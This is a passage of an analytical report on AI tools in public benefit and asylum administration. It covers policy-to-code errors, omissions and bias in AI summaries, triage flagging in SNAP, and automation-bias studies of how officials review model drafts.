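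The staged approach failed because errors accumulated. The summary stated that people aged 51 to 59 must register, but omitted the exemptions for those who are unfit for work or caring for a child under six, so exempt people would have had to register. The outline then exempted every caretaker without checking whom they cared for, which would have excused people who were not exempt. The program finally crashed because it used information it had never collected. The crash was the safest outcome, because if the program had run, it could have issued wrong decisions with no sign of trouble.

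Models now write far better code, so these results no longer show how well they program. But some of the problems had little to do with programming. Even a skilled programmer will encode the wrong policy if the manual is incomplete, and the Georgetown team had no standard set of test cases written by policy experts.

A newer result from another field is better but uneven. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates written policies on access to computer systems into code. Of the policies that the tool accepted, 95.3% produced code that compiled. The code passed 98.9% of negative tests, which normally check that it refuses what the policy forbids, but only 82.2% of positive tests, which check that it allows what the policy permits. In a benefits programme, code with this pattern of errors would be more likely to reject an eligible person than to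 approve an ineligible one. The tool also generated the tests, so a misunderstanding of the policy could produce both faulty code and a test that the code passes.

As with MiDAS, an error in a rule affects everyone the rule covers. It is also harder to see than an error in one file. The inputs are correct, so validating them reveals nothing, and an official who compares similar cases finds them consistent. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes a case in Missouri where policy analysts from outside the agency and people who stood to be affected had to audit a planned algorithm for Medicaid home care before it went live. The paper argues that without their audit, the algorithm would have introduced harmful errors unnoticed.

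An expert can review rules before anyone applies for benefits, which isn't possible with applicants' files. A model's draft of a rule is therefore a reasonable starting point if a policy specialist compares it with the statute and tests it on households just above and below each limit. If an error still gets through, the agency can correct the rule and rerun every affected case, which is much easier than finding misread pay stubs one at a time.

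### "Good cause" and other judgements

Some legal standards cannot be turned into a calculation. For example, unemployment law often lets a worker who quit for "good cause" keep her benefits. A data field can record the reasons that state law lists, but reasons that nobody listed in advance are harder to handle.

A warehouse worker might quit because the brakes on her forklift kept failing, while her employer says a mechanic fixed them after her first complaint. Someone has to decide whom to believe, how serious the danger was, and whether a reasonable person would have stayed. The rule engine only applies a fixed rule to a simple entry, such as "good cause: yes", so whoever makes that entry decides the claim, even if it is the model.

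Breaking the question into smaller fields helps up to a point. The model can look for the date of each complaint and a record of the repair, and a rule can handle answers that neither side disputes. But a rule that two unanswered complaints amount to good cause would not cover a worker who quit after one complaint because the first brake failure nearly killed her. The agency would have to keep adding exceptions or let an official consider the whole situation.

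Choosing a category that looks factual can also require judgement. Suppose the worker writes that she "couldn't put up with the equipment any more". A model that has to choose a reason for leaving might pick "dissatisfied with job" or "unsafe conditions", and the choice could determine whether she receives benefits.

Models can be quite good at recognising the legal issue. Ho and colleagues told five state chatbots that being unhappy with a boss was enough to qualify. None of the replies agreed with this, and four referred to the general eligibility rules and to causes of dissatisfaction, such as unsafe or illegal conditions, that could amount to good cause. That ability would be useful for drafting questions to the forklift driver and her employer, but it does not establish which of them is telling the truth.

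If the undisputed facts allow only one conclusion, an agency can let the rules engine decide. Otherwise, it can leave the good-cause field empty for an official, who then has to form a view before the claim can proceed. If the model had already filled in the field, the official could just click to accept its answer.

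## Can a summary or a flag settle a case before an official reads it?

In a busy office, an official deciding whether someone had good cause to quit may get the facts from a model's summary of the file, and a model may also have picked out which files deserve a close look. The official still makes the decision, but the model has already limited what the official knows about the claim.

### What an official cannot question

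Suppose a baker quits his job and claims unemployment insurance. In a long interview, he complains mostly about late wages and early starts. Halfway through, he mentions that his doctor blames flour dust for his worsening asthma, which could well count as good cause for quitting in his state.

If the model's summary refers to a warning letter that never existed, the official may look for the letter and find that it isn't in the file. If the summary gives the wrong resignation date, it may conflict with the employer's form. But if the summary omits the asthma, the official has no reason to look for anything. She asks sensible questions about wages and shifts, then writes a decision consistent with everything she has read. To discover the omission, she would have to read the interview or happen to ask the baker the right question.

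Linking each sentence of the summary to its source passage would help the official check what the summary includes, but it wouldn't show her what the summary leaves out.

Every summary leaves something out, so the model has to choose which facts to keep. This choice is partly a legal judgement, because the asthma matters only if the law accepts health as a reason to quit. Long files make the task harder. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion on British asylum tools, cites 2024 research in which models relied too heavily on the start and end of a text and struggled with the middle, where the baker mentioned his asthma. The opinion also cites evidence that models miss what a speaker only implies. Newer models may do better at both.

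### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested such summaries on asylum claims in 2024. A wrong refusal of asylum can send someone back to persecution, but the official's task is much like deciding a benefit claim. She has to read a long interview, weigh it against other evidence and apply a legal test.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises official information about the claimant's country. Officials in two offices used the summary tool over two eight-week periods, 60 in the first and 45 in the second. In each period, another 15 worked without it. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

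Officials with summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review transcripts, a saving of 32%. That implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. The policy search tool, which the Home Office tested separately, saved 37 minutes.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an official saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Officials handled those cases in the usual way. Only 26 of the 60 first-phase users answered a survey about the remaining summaries, and 23% of them (about six people) were not fully confident in the information. Only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information, and some interviewees complained that the summaries did not show where to find a statement in the transcript. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) repeats a press report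 that half of the testers said the tool gave them incorrect information, but the evaluation contains no such figure.

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and found them similar in quality. Reviewers attributed none of the faults they found to the tool, and no interviewee thought that a summary had influenced a decision. These results offer limited reassurance because the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty. Officials also could not have told interviewers that an omission affected them if they never learned of the missing fact.

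### From pilot to live use

In the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament dated 20 April, the minister Alex Norris said the summary tool was not yet in operational use. According to a second Home Office answer, dated 28 April, the tool went live on 27 April. Policy search had been available to all asylum decision-makers since July 2025.

Specialists no longer checked every summary once the tool went into live use. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a digital rights organisation's report on the first months of live use, found no quality assurance of the summaries beyond occasional sampling. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the figures. Between April and July 2026, specialists checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases the Home Office processed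 in that time. In the first assessment, 22% failed. At a second stage, specialists examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but they do not prove that the tool got worse. Open Rights Group could not establish what counted as a failure, and the specialists may have applied a stricter standard than before. The more important change is that almost every summary now reaches an official without a specialist having looked at it, whereas in the pilot no bad summary reached an official. The pilot's finding on decision quality therefore comes from a safer arrangement than the one now in use.

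The time a full check takes could explain why the Home Office would drop it. A specialist has to know what is in the transcript to find an omission. If reading a transcript takes about 72 minutes and a summary saves the official 23 minutes, checking each summary thoroughly could take more time than the tool saves.

The time savings have not yet appeared in the national figures either. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were on average about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Many other things may have slowed the system, so the tool may not be responsible.

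The policy search tool has even less protection. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. EIN reported that by August another minister had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

### Does the official still have to read the transcript?

Three barristers wrote the March 2026 legal opinion for Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. In their view, an official may lawfully use a summary as an aid if she also considers the whole transcript.

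The law requires an official to consider all the relevant material herself, including the claimant's testimony, so she cannot rely on a tool's summary instead. If she does and the summary omitted a relevant fact, she has probably failed in that duty. If the summary contained a significant error, her decision may rest on a factual mistake, which is another ground for challenging it in court.

The barristers also doubt that officials could save much time if they had to check each summary against the full transcript, so they suspect that officials rely on the summaries to some extent.

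The pilot suggests a more innocent explanation, that the summary replaced only a second reading of the transcript. Users described the summary as a refresher, so an official who had first read the transcript weeks earlier might use it to recall the case before writing the decision. But the Home Office relied on officials' own reports of the time they spent, which cannot show which reading the summary replaced.

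Ministers reply that a person makes every decision. Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence and case notes specific to the claimant before deciding, and that they cannot use the tool to decide a claim. Norris also said that quality checks assess whether officials considered every supporting document submitted. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that officials do not have to check the tool's output against the original, so the quality of oversight depends on each official.

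Both accounts can be true. An official who reads a transcript attentively will probably notice a crucial passage that the summary left out, even if she doesn't compare the two. If she skims it because she thinks she already knows the case, she may miss the passage and still believe that she has followed the rule. The barristers want technical measures that compel officials to view the source material, and an audit trail to confirm that they did. The trail could show whether an official opened the transcript, but not how carefully she read it.

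They also suggest that the software could label the transcript instead of summarizing it, for example by listing the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. Such a list can omit a passage too, but it sends the official to the claimant's own words, where she may notice something nearby that the list missed.

Another safeguard would be to show the claimant the summary. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary of it. The Home Office does not tell them that the tool exists. In response to a freedom of information request, it explained that the summary is only an additional aid and that the official must still review the full transcript. The barristers think that fairness requires disclosure. Disclosure could also help catch omissions, because the claimant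 knows what she said. The baker, for example, would probably have noticed that the summary left out the asthma.

The legal opinion is advice to a campaign group, and a court might disagree with it. The government's borders inspector may also look into the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the following year.

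### When omissions follow a pattern

An official who reads the original record can catch individual omissions in a summary, but she can't tell whether the model leaves out more about some groups than others, because she never sees the summary it would have written about someone from another group with the same history. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) made that comparison using real care records of 617 older people from a London local authority.

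Each record was a social worker's description of someone's needs, between 200 and 500 words long. Rickman used a model to create a second version of each that differed only in gender, so Mrs Smith became Mr Smith with the same diagnosis and poor mobility. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were new in 2024, and Rickman included two from 2019, BART and T5, as benchmarks. Because the two versions of each record contained the same facts, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

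The table shows how often terms on three themes appeared in the summaries.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. These average gaps are small, but individual pairs of summaries could differ widely. In one pair, the man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. In the other summary, the woman with the same record had "health complications". Gemma also described men as "unable" to do something 373 times, compared with 276 for women, and more often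 wrote that women were managing "despite" their limitations.

Rickman then searched the 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms to see whether the models had invented illnesses for one gender or left them out for the other. The search found only 18 invented mentions, so the gap in Gemma's output came mainly from omissions. An agency that checked these summaries only for false statements would have passed nearly all of them.

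The study did not measure whether anyone received less care. A care manager normally also meets the person, which should correct some false impressions, though Rickman doubts it would correct them all. The records were short, and the models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But two models released in the same year gave very different results, so an agency cannot assume a new model is fair because the last one was. It can repeat the swap test on its own files whenever it changes models, and can run it for ethnicity or age too. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in its summary pilot, but it had too few cases to test every characteristic.

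### Cases that a model picks out

Triage affects the decision earlier than a summary does. Michigan's SNAP case reader, MiCARA (Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant), combines AI with rules-based indicators, according to Blake. It completed 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors.

The $150,000 may not cover all 17,500 reviews. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports testimony by David Knezek, the agency's chief operating officer, that the tool caught the $150,000 in about 1,500 case reads. That would be about $100 per case read, compared with less than $9 if the total came from all 17,500. These are also potential errors, and officials may have found that some were not errors when they looked at the files.

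Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a correct case. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of the 17,500 cases contain an error, and that a tool finds 80% of those errors but also flags 10% of the correct cases. It would rightly flag 1,400 cases and wrongly flag 1,575. The tool would classify about nine in ten of all 17,500 cases correctly, but more than half of the households it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

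Nevada's risk-scoring software, from the company SAS, analyses the whole SNAP caseload so that staff can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. Blake reports that, according to SAS, the software helped staff identify $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months. West Virginia expects to have the same system fully running by early 2027.

Much of this work does not involve a language model. MiCARA's rules-based indicators are fixed checks, though it is unclear from public descriptions what kind of AI it adds to them. A conventional statistical model can produce risk scores like Nevada's from the data in a case file. A wrongly flagged household faces the same problem whatever software is used, although an agency can explain a fixed rule more easily than a score from a model trained on past cases.

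All three states say staff make the decisions, and a Michigan spokesperson said the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". These statements may well be accurate, and they give a household someone to hold to account. But a specialist can be responsible for a decision without having chosen which cases get extra scrutiny.

### Delay without a denial

A mistaken flag can harm a household even if nobody denies the claim. Suppose a cleaner whose hours vary from week to week applies for food assistance after a bad month. The software flags her case because her latest pay stub is well below the wages her employer reported for the previous quarter. An official sees the flag and asks for a letter from the employer to confirm her hours.

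That is a reasonable request, and the cleaner has ten days to respond. If her employer takes three weeks to send the letter, her food assistance may arrive late even though her application was correct from the start. If the letter never comes, the official may close the application because a document is missing. The agency's records would then show an incomplete application and a decision by a member of staff, so anyone searching them for wrongful denials by AI would miss her case.

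Nevada has said that its tool has caused no erroneous denials and has not delayed anyone's benefits. To support the claim about delays, the state would need to compare flagged cases with similar unflagged ones on how many documents staff requested, how long the first payment took and how many applicants gave up. A lack of complaints would not be enough, because a household that drops out may never learn that software flagged its case.

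Other changes make the tool's effect harder to isolate. The Nevada Independent reports that the state is also requiring proof of rent and utility costs and reviewing eligibility twice a year instead of once, to try to avoid federal charges for payment errors. A household may have to produce more documents with or without a flag.

In Michigan, the American Civil Liberties Union has asked the agency for records about MiCARA. Michigan Public reports that the group wants to know what stops the agency from wrongly withholding payments it had properly cleared. The group also asked whether the tool makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with people who speak English as a second language. These applicants may find it hardest to answer a request for more proof.

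A correct flag can help a household. If it leads staff to notice before the first payment that they have counted someone's wages twice, she gets the right amount from the start. She also avoids having to repay money a year later if staff catch an overpayment early. Michigan has not published enough to show whether a tool like MiCARA helps households overall, which depends on how many flags are correct and how quickly staff clear the rest.

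### Files without a flag

The invented tool in the earlier example would also miss 350 of the 1,750 cases with errors, though staff working without it might have missed those too. Knezek said that MiCARA had reviewed far more cases in three months than a person or team could in a year, so without it, many of the files it passes would never have had a second look.

Unflagged cases are worse off only if officials start to treat the absence of a flag as a clearance. An official who used to read every application with moderate care may now spend most of the day on flagged cases and approve the others quickly. Total errors could still fall, but most of those left would be of types the software cannot detect.

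An agency may find it hard to tell from its own results which errors the tool misses. If staff closely examine only flagged cases, they find only the errors the tool could point to. The agency might then use those findings to judge or update the tool, which would make it look more complete than it is. Staff would also have to examine some unflagged files to find the missed errors.

The errors a flagging tool misses depend partly on what the agency set it to find. SAS reported Nevada's early results as overpayments, which are errors that cost the government money. A tool that ranked cases by likely overpayment would put underpayments near the bottom. Suppose a clerk enters a tenant's rent as $500 instead of $900, and the tenant receives less food assistance than she is due. With no flag on the case, the official has no particular reason to check the rent, and the tenant may not know how the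 agency calculated her benefit.

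## Do officials notice when the model is wrong?

The tenant's rent goes uncorrected because nothing on the screen prompts the official to look at it. In other cases the mistake is in a draft that the official reads and signs. Researchers count both as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that summarises this research, uses the standard terms for them. An official makes an error of commission when she follows bad advice, such as a drafted denial based on a misread wage, and an error of omission when she approves a faulty file because it carries no flag.

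### Why people stop checking

People can make either error without being lazy. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their explanation that people have limited attention and must choose where to direct it. They are especially likely to skip an independent check when they already have a lot to think about.

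Suppose an official with a new drafting tool at first compares every draft with the whole file, which takes twenty minutes per draft. The first forty drafts are all correct, so she has spent more than thirteen hours finding no errors while claimants with messier files waited. She sensibly checks the next drafts less thoroughly, but the forty-first may leave out the baker's asthma. She will probably never find out, and will still think the tool is always right, because an official normally hears about a wrong denial only if the claimant appeals.

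Whether officials notice errors also depends on how hard the output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. An official can compare a wage with a pay stub in seconds, but she has to read the whole interview to confirm that a claimant never mentioned his health.

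People can also trust a tool too little. *Trusting the Tool* calls this disuse, and false alarms are a common cause. Ideally an official would rely on correct drafts and reject wrong ones, but she can only do that if she has some way to tell them apart.

Evidence on how often professionals show automation bias is mixed. Among the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found it and four did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, or gave professionals a task outside their job. The four that did not find it all tested professionals on their own kind of work. That is encouraging for benefit offices, where officials have training and a reason to care about the result.

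Radiologists reading mammograms are also professionals doing their own work, but they did badly in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%.

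### A trial with food assistance questions

The radiologists saw only a suggested category, whereas a language model gives its user sentences and reasons. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advice about SNAP rules with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and they help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims.

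Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's version of SNAP. The researchers based the questions on common mistakes in federal quality-control data, and professional SNAP case auditors verified the answers. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. A card beside it listed the client's age, disability status and other details. A client over 60 who receives Social Security can deduct the cost, but a younger client without a disability cannot.

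A control group of 31 caseworkers answered alone, while the other 94 saw a simulated chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance from text that language models had written. They set how many of the 45 suggestions would be wrong for each person, from none to 21, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 100% down to 53%.

Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right. The questions were meant to be difficult, and guessing would have produced only 20 to 25%. Caseworkers averaged 57% with the weakest chatbots (53 to 73% accurate), 73% with mid-range chatbots (80 to 93%), and 76% with the best (96 to 100%). An agency that looked only at these averages would have good reason to buy the tool.

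Individual wrong suggestions appear to have a very different effect. The table shows how often caseworkers correctly answered the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
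| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The last column is roughly the share of wrong drafts that an official corrects, which was less than one in five. Caseworkers would have got 38% of these questions right on their own, so wrong suggestions roughly halved their correct answers.

The results on the easy questions are the most worrying. Three in four caseworkers were right without help, but fewer than one in three were right after reading a wrong suggestion. Agencies rely on this kind of knowledge when they expect staff to spot a model's obvious mistakes. The four easy questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the medium questions show a similar drop.

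On the hard questions, the caseworkers' unaided score was about what guessing would produce, so reading the suggestion more carefully would not have helped unless they had also looked up the rule. Most of the 35 questions were hard, which suggests that the models tended to go wrong where people did too. That is unfortunate for an agency that relies on review, because reviewers are most useful when they can answer the questions the tool gets wrong.

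Four questions in the test had answers that depended on the client's circumstances, like the one about travel costs. Caseworkers got 33% of these right on their own and 7% when given a wrong suggestion. Four questions is a very small sample, but they resemble most of an adjudicator's work, which is applying rules to one person's circumstances.

Carelessness explains little of this. Halfway through, the researchers inserted a question that told participants to choose an answer they would normally avoid, and 37% missed the instruction. But those who followed it did hardly better when the suggestion was wrong, answering 21% of questions correctly compared with 18.5% for all participants. On the easy questions they did slightly worse than the whole group. People with suggestions didn't rush either, taking a median of 37 seconds per question compared with 38 for the control group. They may have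 spent time reading the suggestion instead of working out the answer.

### Trust that had nothing to do with quality

After the test, the caseworkers estimated, on average, that 76% of the suggestions had been correct. The correlation between their estimates and the actual shares was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A caseworker's estimate was therefore almost no help in telling whether she had used a perfect chatbot or one that was wrong nearly half the time.

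How often they agreed with the chatbot also did not differ significantly with its quality. It depended more on how often the same person had agreed earlier in the test, so some people were more inclined to agree than others.

The share of drafts that staff reject may not show an agency whether they are exercising real judgement. The caseworkers in this trial reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and that figure would have been much the same whether the tool was excellent or terrible. Staff surveys have the same weakness, including the one in which the Home Office asked asylum officials how confident they were in its summaries.

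Medical students had similar trouble in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

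### Correct advice that people rejected

The SNAP caseworkers also turned down a lot of good advice. Their scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy until it reached about 80%, then started to lag behind it, and the gap was wide above 90%. Even caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got just 65% of the hard questions right, when they could have scored 100% by copying them. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and believe it comes from a lack of trust.

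The same people followed wrong suggestions and rejected right ones because they could not tell them apart. If a tool is right 95% of the time and an official rejects 30 of every 100 drafts without knowing which are faulty, about 28 of the drafts she rejects will be correct, and she will still approve three or four of the five faulty ones.

Doctors have also failed to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model while others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score among the 50 participants was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

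Expertise can make people more likely to reject correct advice. According to Medical Economics, a trade publication, about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so most. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which more experienced participants relied less on the software. It warns that experience may protect people from bad advice but also lead them to ignore good advice. An agency that assigns experienced officials to review drafts could therefore accept fewer of the model's errors but reject more of its correct drafts.

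Gosciak and colleagues think that, as chatbots improve, people ignoring correct advice is a much larger problem than people trusting wrong advice. They are probably right as far as average accuracy is concerned, because most of a very accurate chatbot's suggestions are correct and people have few chances to follow a wrong one.

A model error that officials accept can recur in every similar claim, whereas officials reject correct drafts for their own reasons and on different cases, so those mistakes stay scattered. An agency should therefore give more weight to accepted errors than their effect on the average would suggest. It still shouldn't ignore wrongly rejected drafts, since a family can lose food assistance when an official overrules a correct one.

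### From the test to the benefit office

Government officials would probably have done better than the caseworkers in the SNAP trial. Government eligibility workers have more training in SNAP and handle fewer programmes. Only 4% of the participants said they were very familiar with the material, and on average they thought about half the questions resembled situations they met at work. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, whereas an official can check the policy manual or ask a colleague. The researchers and SNAP experts had also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find.

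Other features made the task easier than real adjudication. The right answer was always one of four or five options on the screen. A short card contained the relevant facts, so nobody had to find them in a long file or decide which of two people was telling the truth. There was no queue of claimants. However, no real claimant would go hungry after a mistake, and that risk might have made an official more careful.

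It is hard to say how these differences balance out, and the catch rate in a benefit office could well be higher than 18.5%. But the drop was large on questions that people could answer by themselves, so better training in the rules is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, in which caseworkers used an AI chatbot on benefit programmes in their daily work, and a randomised trial in which the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%. This is probably the trial by Gosciak and colleagues, since accuracy there rose from 49% to about 70%, a relative improvement of a little over 40%. The chatbot gave caseworkers plain-language summaries of dense manuals, although the summaries still required a tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level. Caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over the weeks unless their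 organisations kept encouraging them.

The Los Angeles caseworkers could choose not to consult the chatbot, and people may abandon a chatbot because they distrust it or just because typing a question is a nuisance. Participants in the trial saw a suggestion with every question whether they wanted one or not, much as an official using a drafting tool receives a draft with each case. In that respect the trial resembles an agency's drafting tool more closely than the pilot does.

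### Doctors and faulty advice

Medical trials offer more evidence on professionals who use language models. In 2025, researchers recruited doctors from several institutions in Pakistan for the randomised trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and the doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

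So training and the freedom to ignore the tool did not fully protect these doctors. It is less clear how much harm the bad advice did, because the comparison group had perfect advice, and that help may explain part of the gap. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap came from the bad advice.

A real-world trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists had a more reassuring result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not, out of concern that doctors might copy the model's assessments instead of thinking for themselves. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

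Similar notes suggest that the doctors were not adopting the model's text wholesale, though they do not prove that the doctors would have caught a mistake. One possible reason is that a specialist examines the patient and can ask questions, so she has information that did not come from the software. An unemployment referee who hears both witnesses also has such information. An adjudicator who sees only a file and its summary has much less to check the draft against.

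### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may also be more willing to accept a wrong draft about some people than about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, before language models were in common use. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

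In the first experiment, with members of the public, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The researchers took this as evidence against automation bias. This doesn't conflict with the SNAP results, because the Dutch experiments tested whether people follow advice more when it comes from a machine, while Gosciak and colleagues tested whether people do worse with wrong advice than with none. Wrong advice can make people do worse even if they would have trusted a human adviser just as much.

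The second experiment, also with the public, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The effect was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

They then repeated the design with civil servants, who showed neither extra deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. The lack of selective adherence may be due to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which was in the news at the time and which the researchers suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. In that scandal, the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and had used a discriminatory algorithm. If the researchers are right, the effect could fade as memories of the scandal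 do.

Selective adherence could produce unequal results even when the model treats everyone alike. Suppose a tool wrongly drafts a fraud referral for one in fifty claimants in every ethnic group. If officials question the referrals of claimants who seem respectable to them and sign the rest, the final decisions will be biased even though the drafts were not. An audit of the model alone would miss this. Gosciak and colleagues found that changing a client's age or gender made no significant difference to caseworkers' accuracy, but they did not test ethnicity.

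### What better models change

The SNAP trial's results are still relevant, even though its wrong suggestions came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which far more capable models have since replaced. The researchers set the accuracy of the simulated chatbots themselves, so the best of these can stand in for a newer model.

The main effect of a better model is that fewer drafts are wrong, so officials have fewer mistakes to miss. That could easily outweigh any loss of vigilance. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots did best, even though they ignored much of the advice.

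When the model makes fewer errors, an official also rarely sees one. Suppose she reviews fifteen drafts a day. If one in twenty is wrong, she will see a bad draft on most days. If one in five hundred is wrong, she will see one about every seven weeks, with hundreds of correct drafts in between. The theory of limited attention predicts that she will gradually stop looking for errors.

The SNAP trial does not confirm that prediction. When participants had only one wrong suggestion, it came at question 43 or 44, after more than forty correct ones. Yet agreement did not differ significantly between parts of the test with many errors and parts with few. But the groups were small, and at the median pace the test took only about half an hour. Attention could be quite different over months of routine work.

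Better models also give officials fewer clues that a draft is wrong, such as clumsy sentences or obvious contradictions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested it directly. The trial gives an indirect hint, because SNAP experts helped choose the most plausible wrong suggestions, and these may resemble a newer model's mistakes more than GPT-4o's usual ones.

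The remaining errors are also likely to concern questions that people find difficult. In the trial, caseworkers without help answered the hard questions no better than chance. On such questions, even an official who reads every draft carefully may not notice an error.

Some evidence supports letting a good enough model decide alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform medical AI by itself, and anyone in the SNAP trial with a perfect chatbot would have done better to copy it. But Gosciak and colleagues knew which chatbots were perfect because they had an answer key, which an agency doesn't have for its live claims. The near-zero correlation in the trial also suggests that an agency can't learn how accurate its tool is by asking the officials who use it.

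## Do backlogs and time pressure turn review into a formality?

Agencies mostly buy drafting tools to save time, but checking a draft carefully also takes time. An agency can have both thorough checking and faster work if its officials still finish well before they would have without the draft. But if thorough checking takes up all the time saved, an agency with a long queue can only speed up by checking less.

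### A trial without a queue

Colorado's unemployment agency took part in an unusually careful test of a tool that helps adjudicators write questions to workers and employers. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built the tool with the agency and the US Department of Labor, and describe it in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026). Adjudicators had been writing these questions by hand. Many kept their own questions in a spreadsheet, pasted the closest match into the case system and edited it to fit the claim.

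The tool used two models. The first read the worker's claim and the employer's response and suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among these topics or typed her own instructions, and the second model drafted the questions. She could then edit, delete or add questions before finalising the list.

Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. They were supposed to complete ten claims a week, using the tool every other week. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and the trial produced 788 questionnaires. Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing whether a person or the model had written them.

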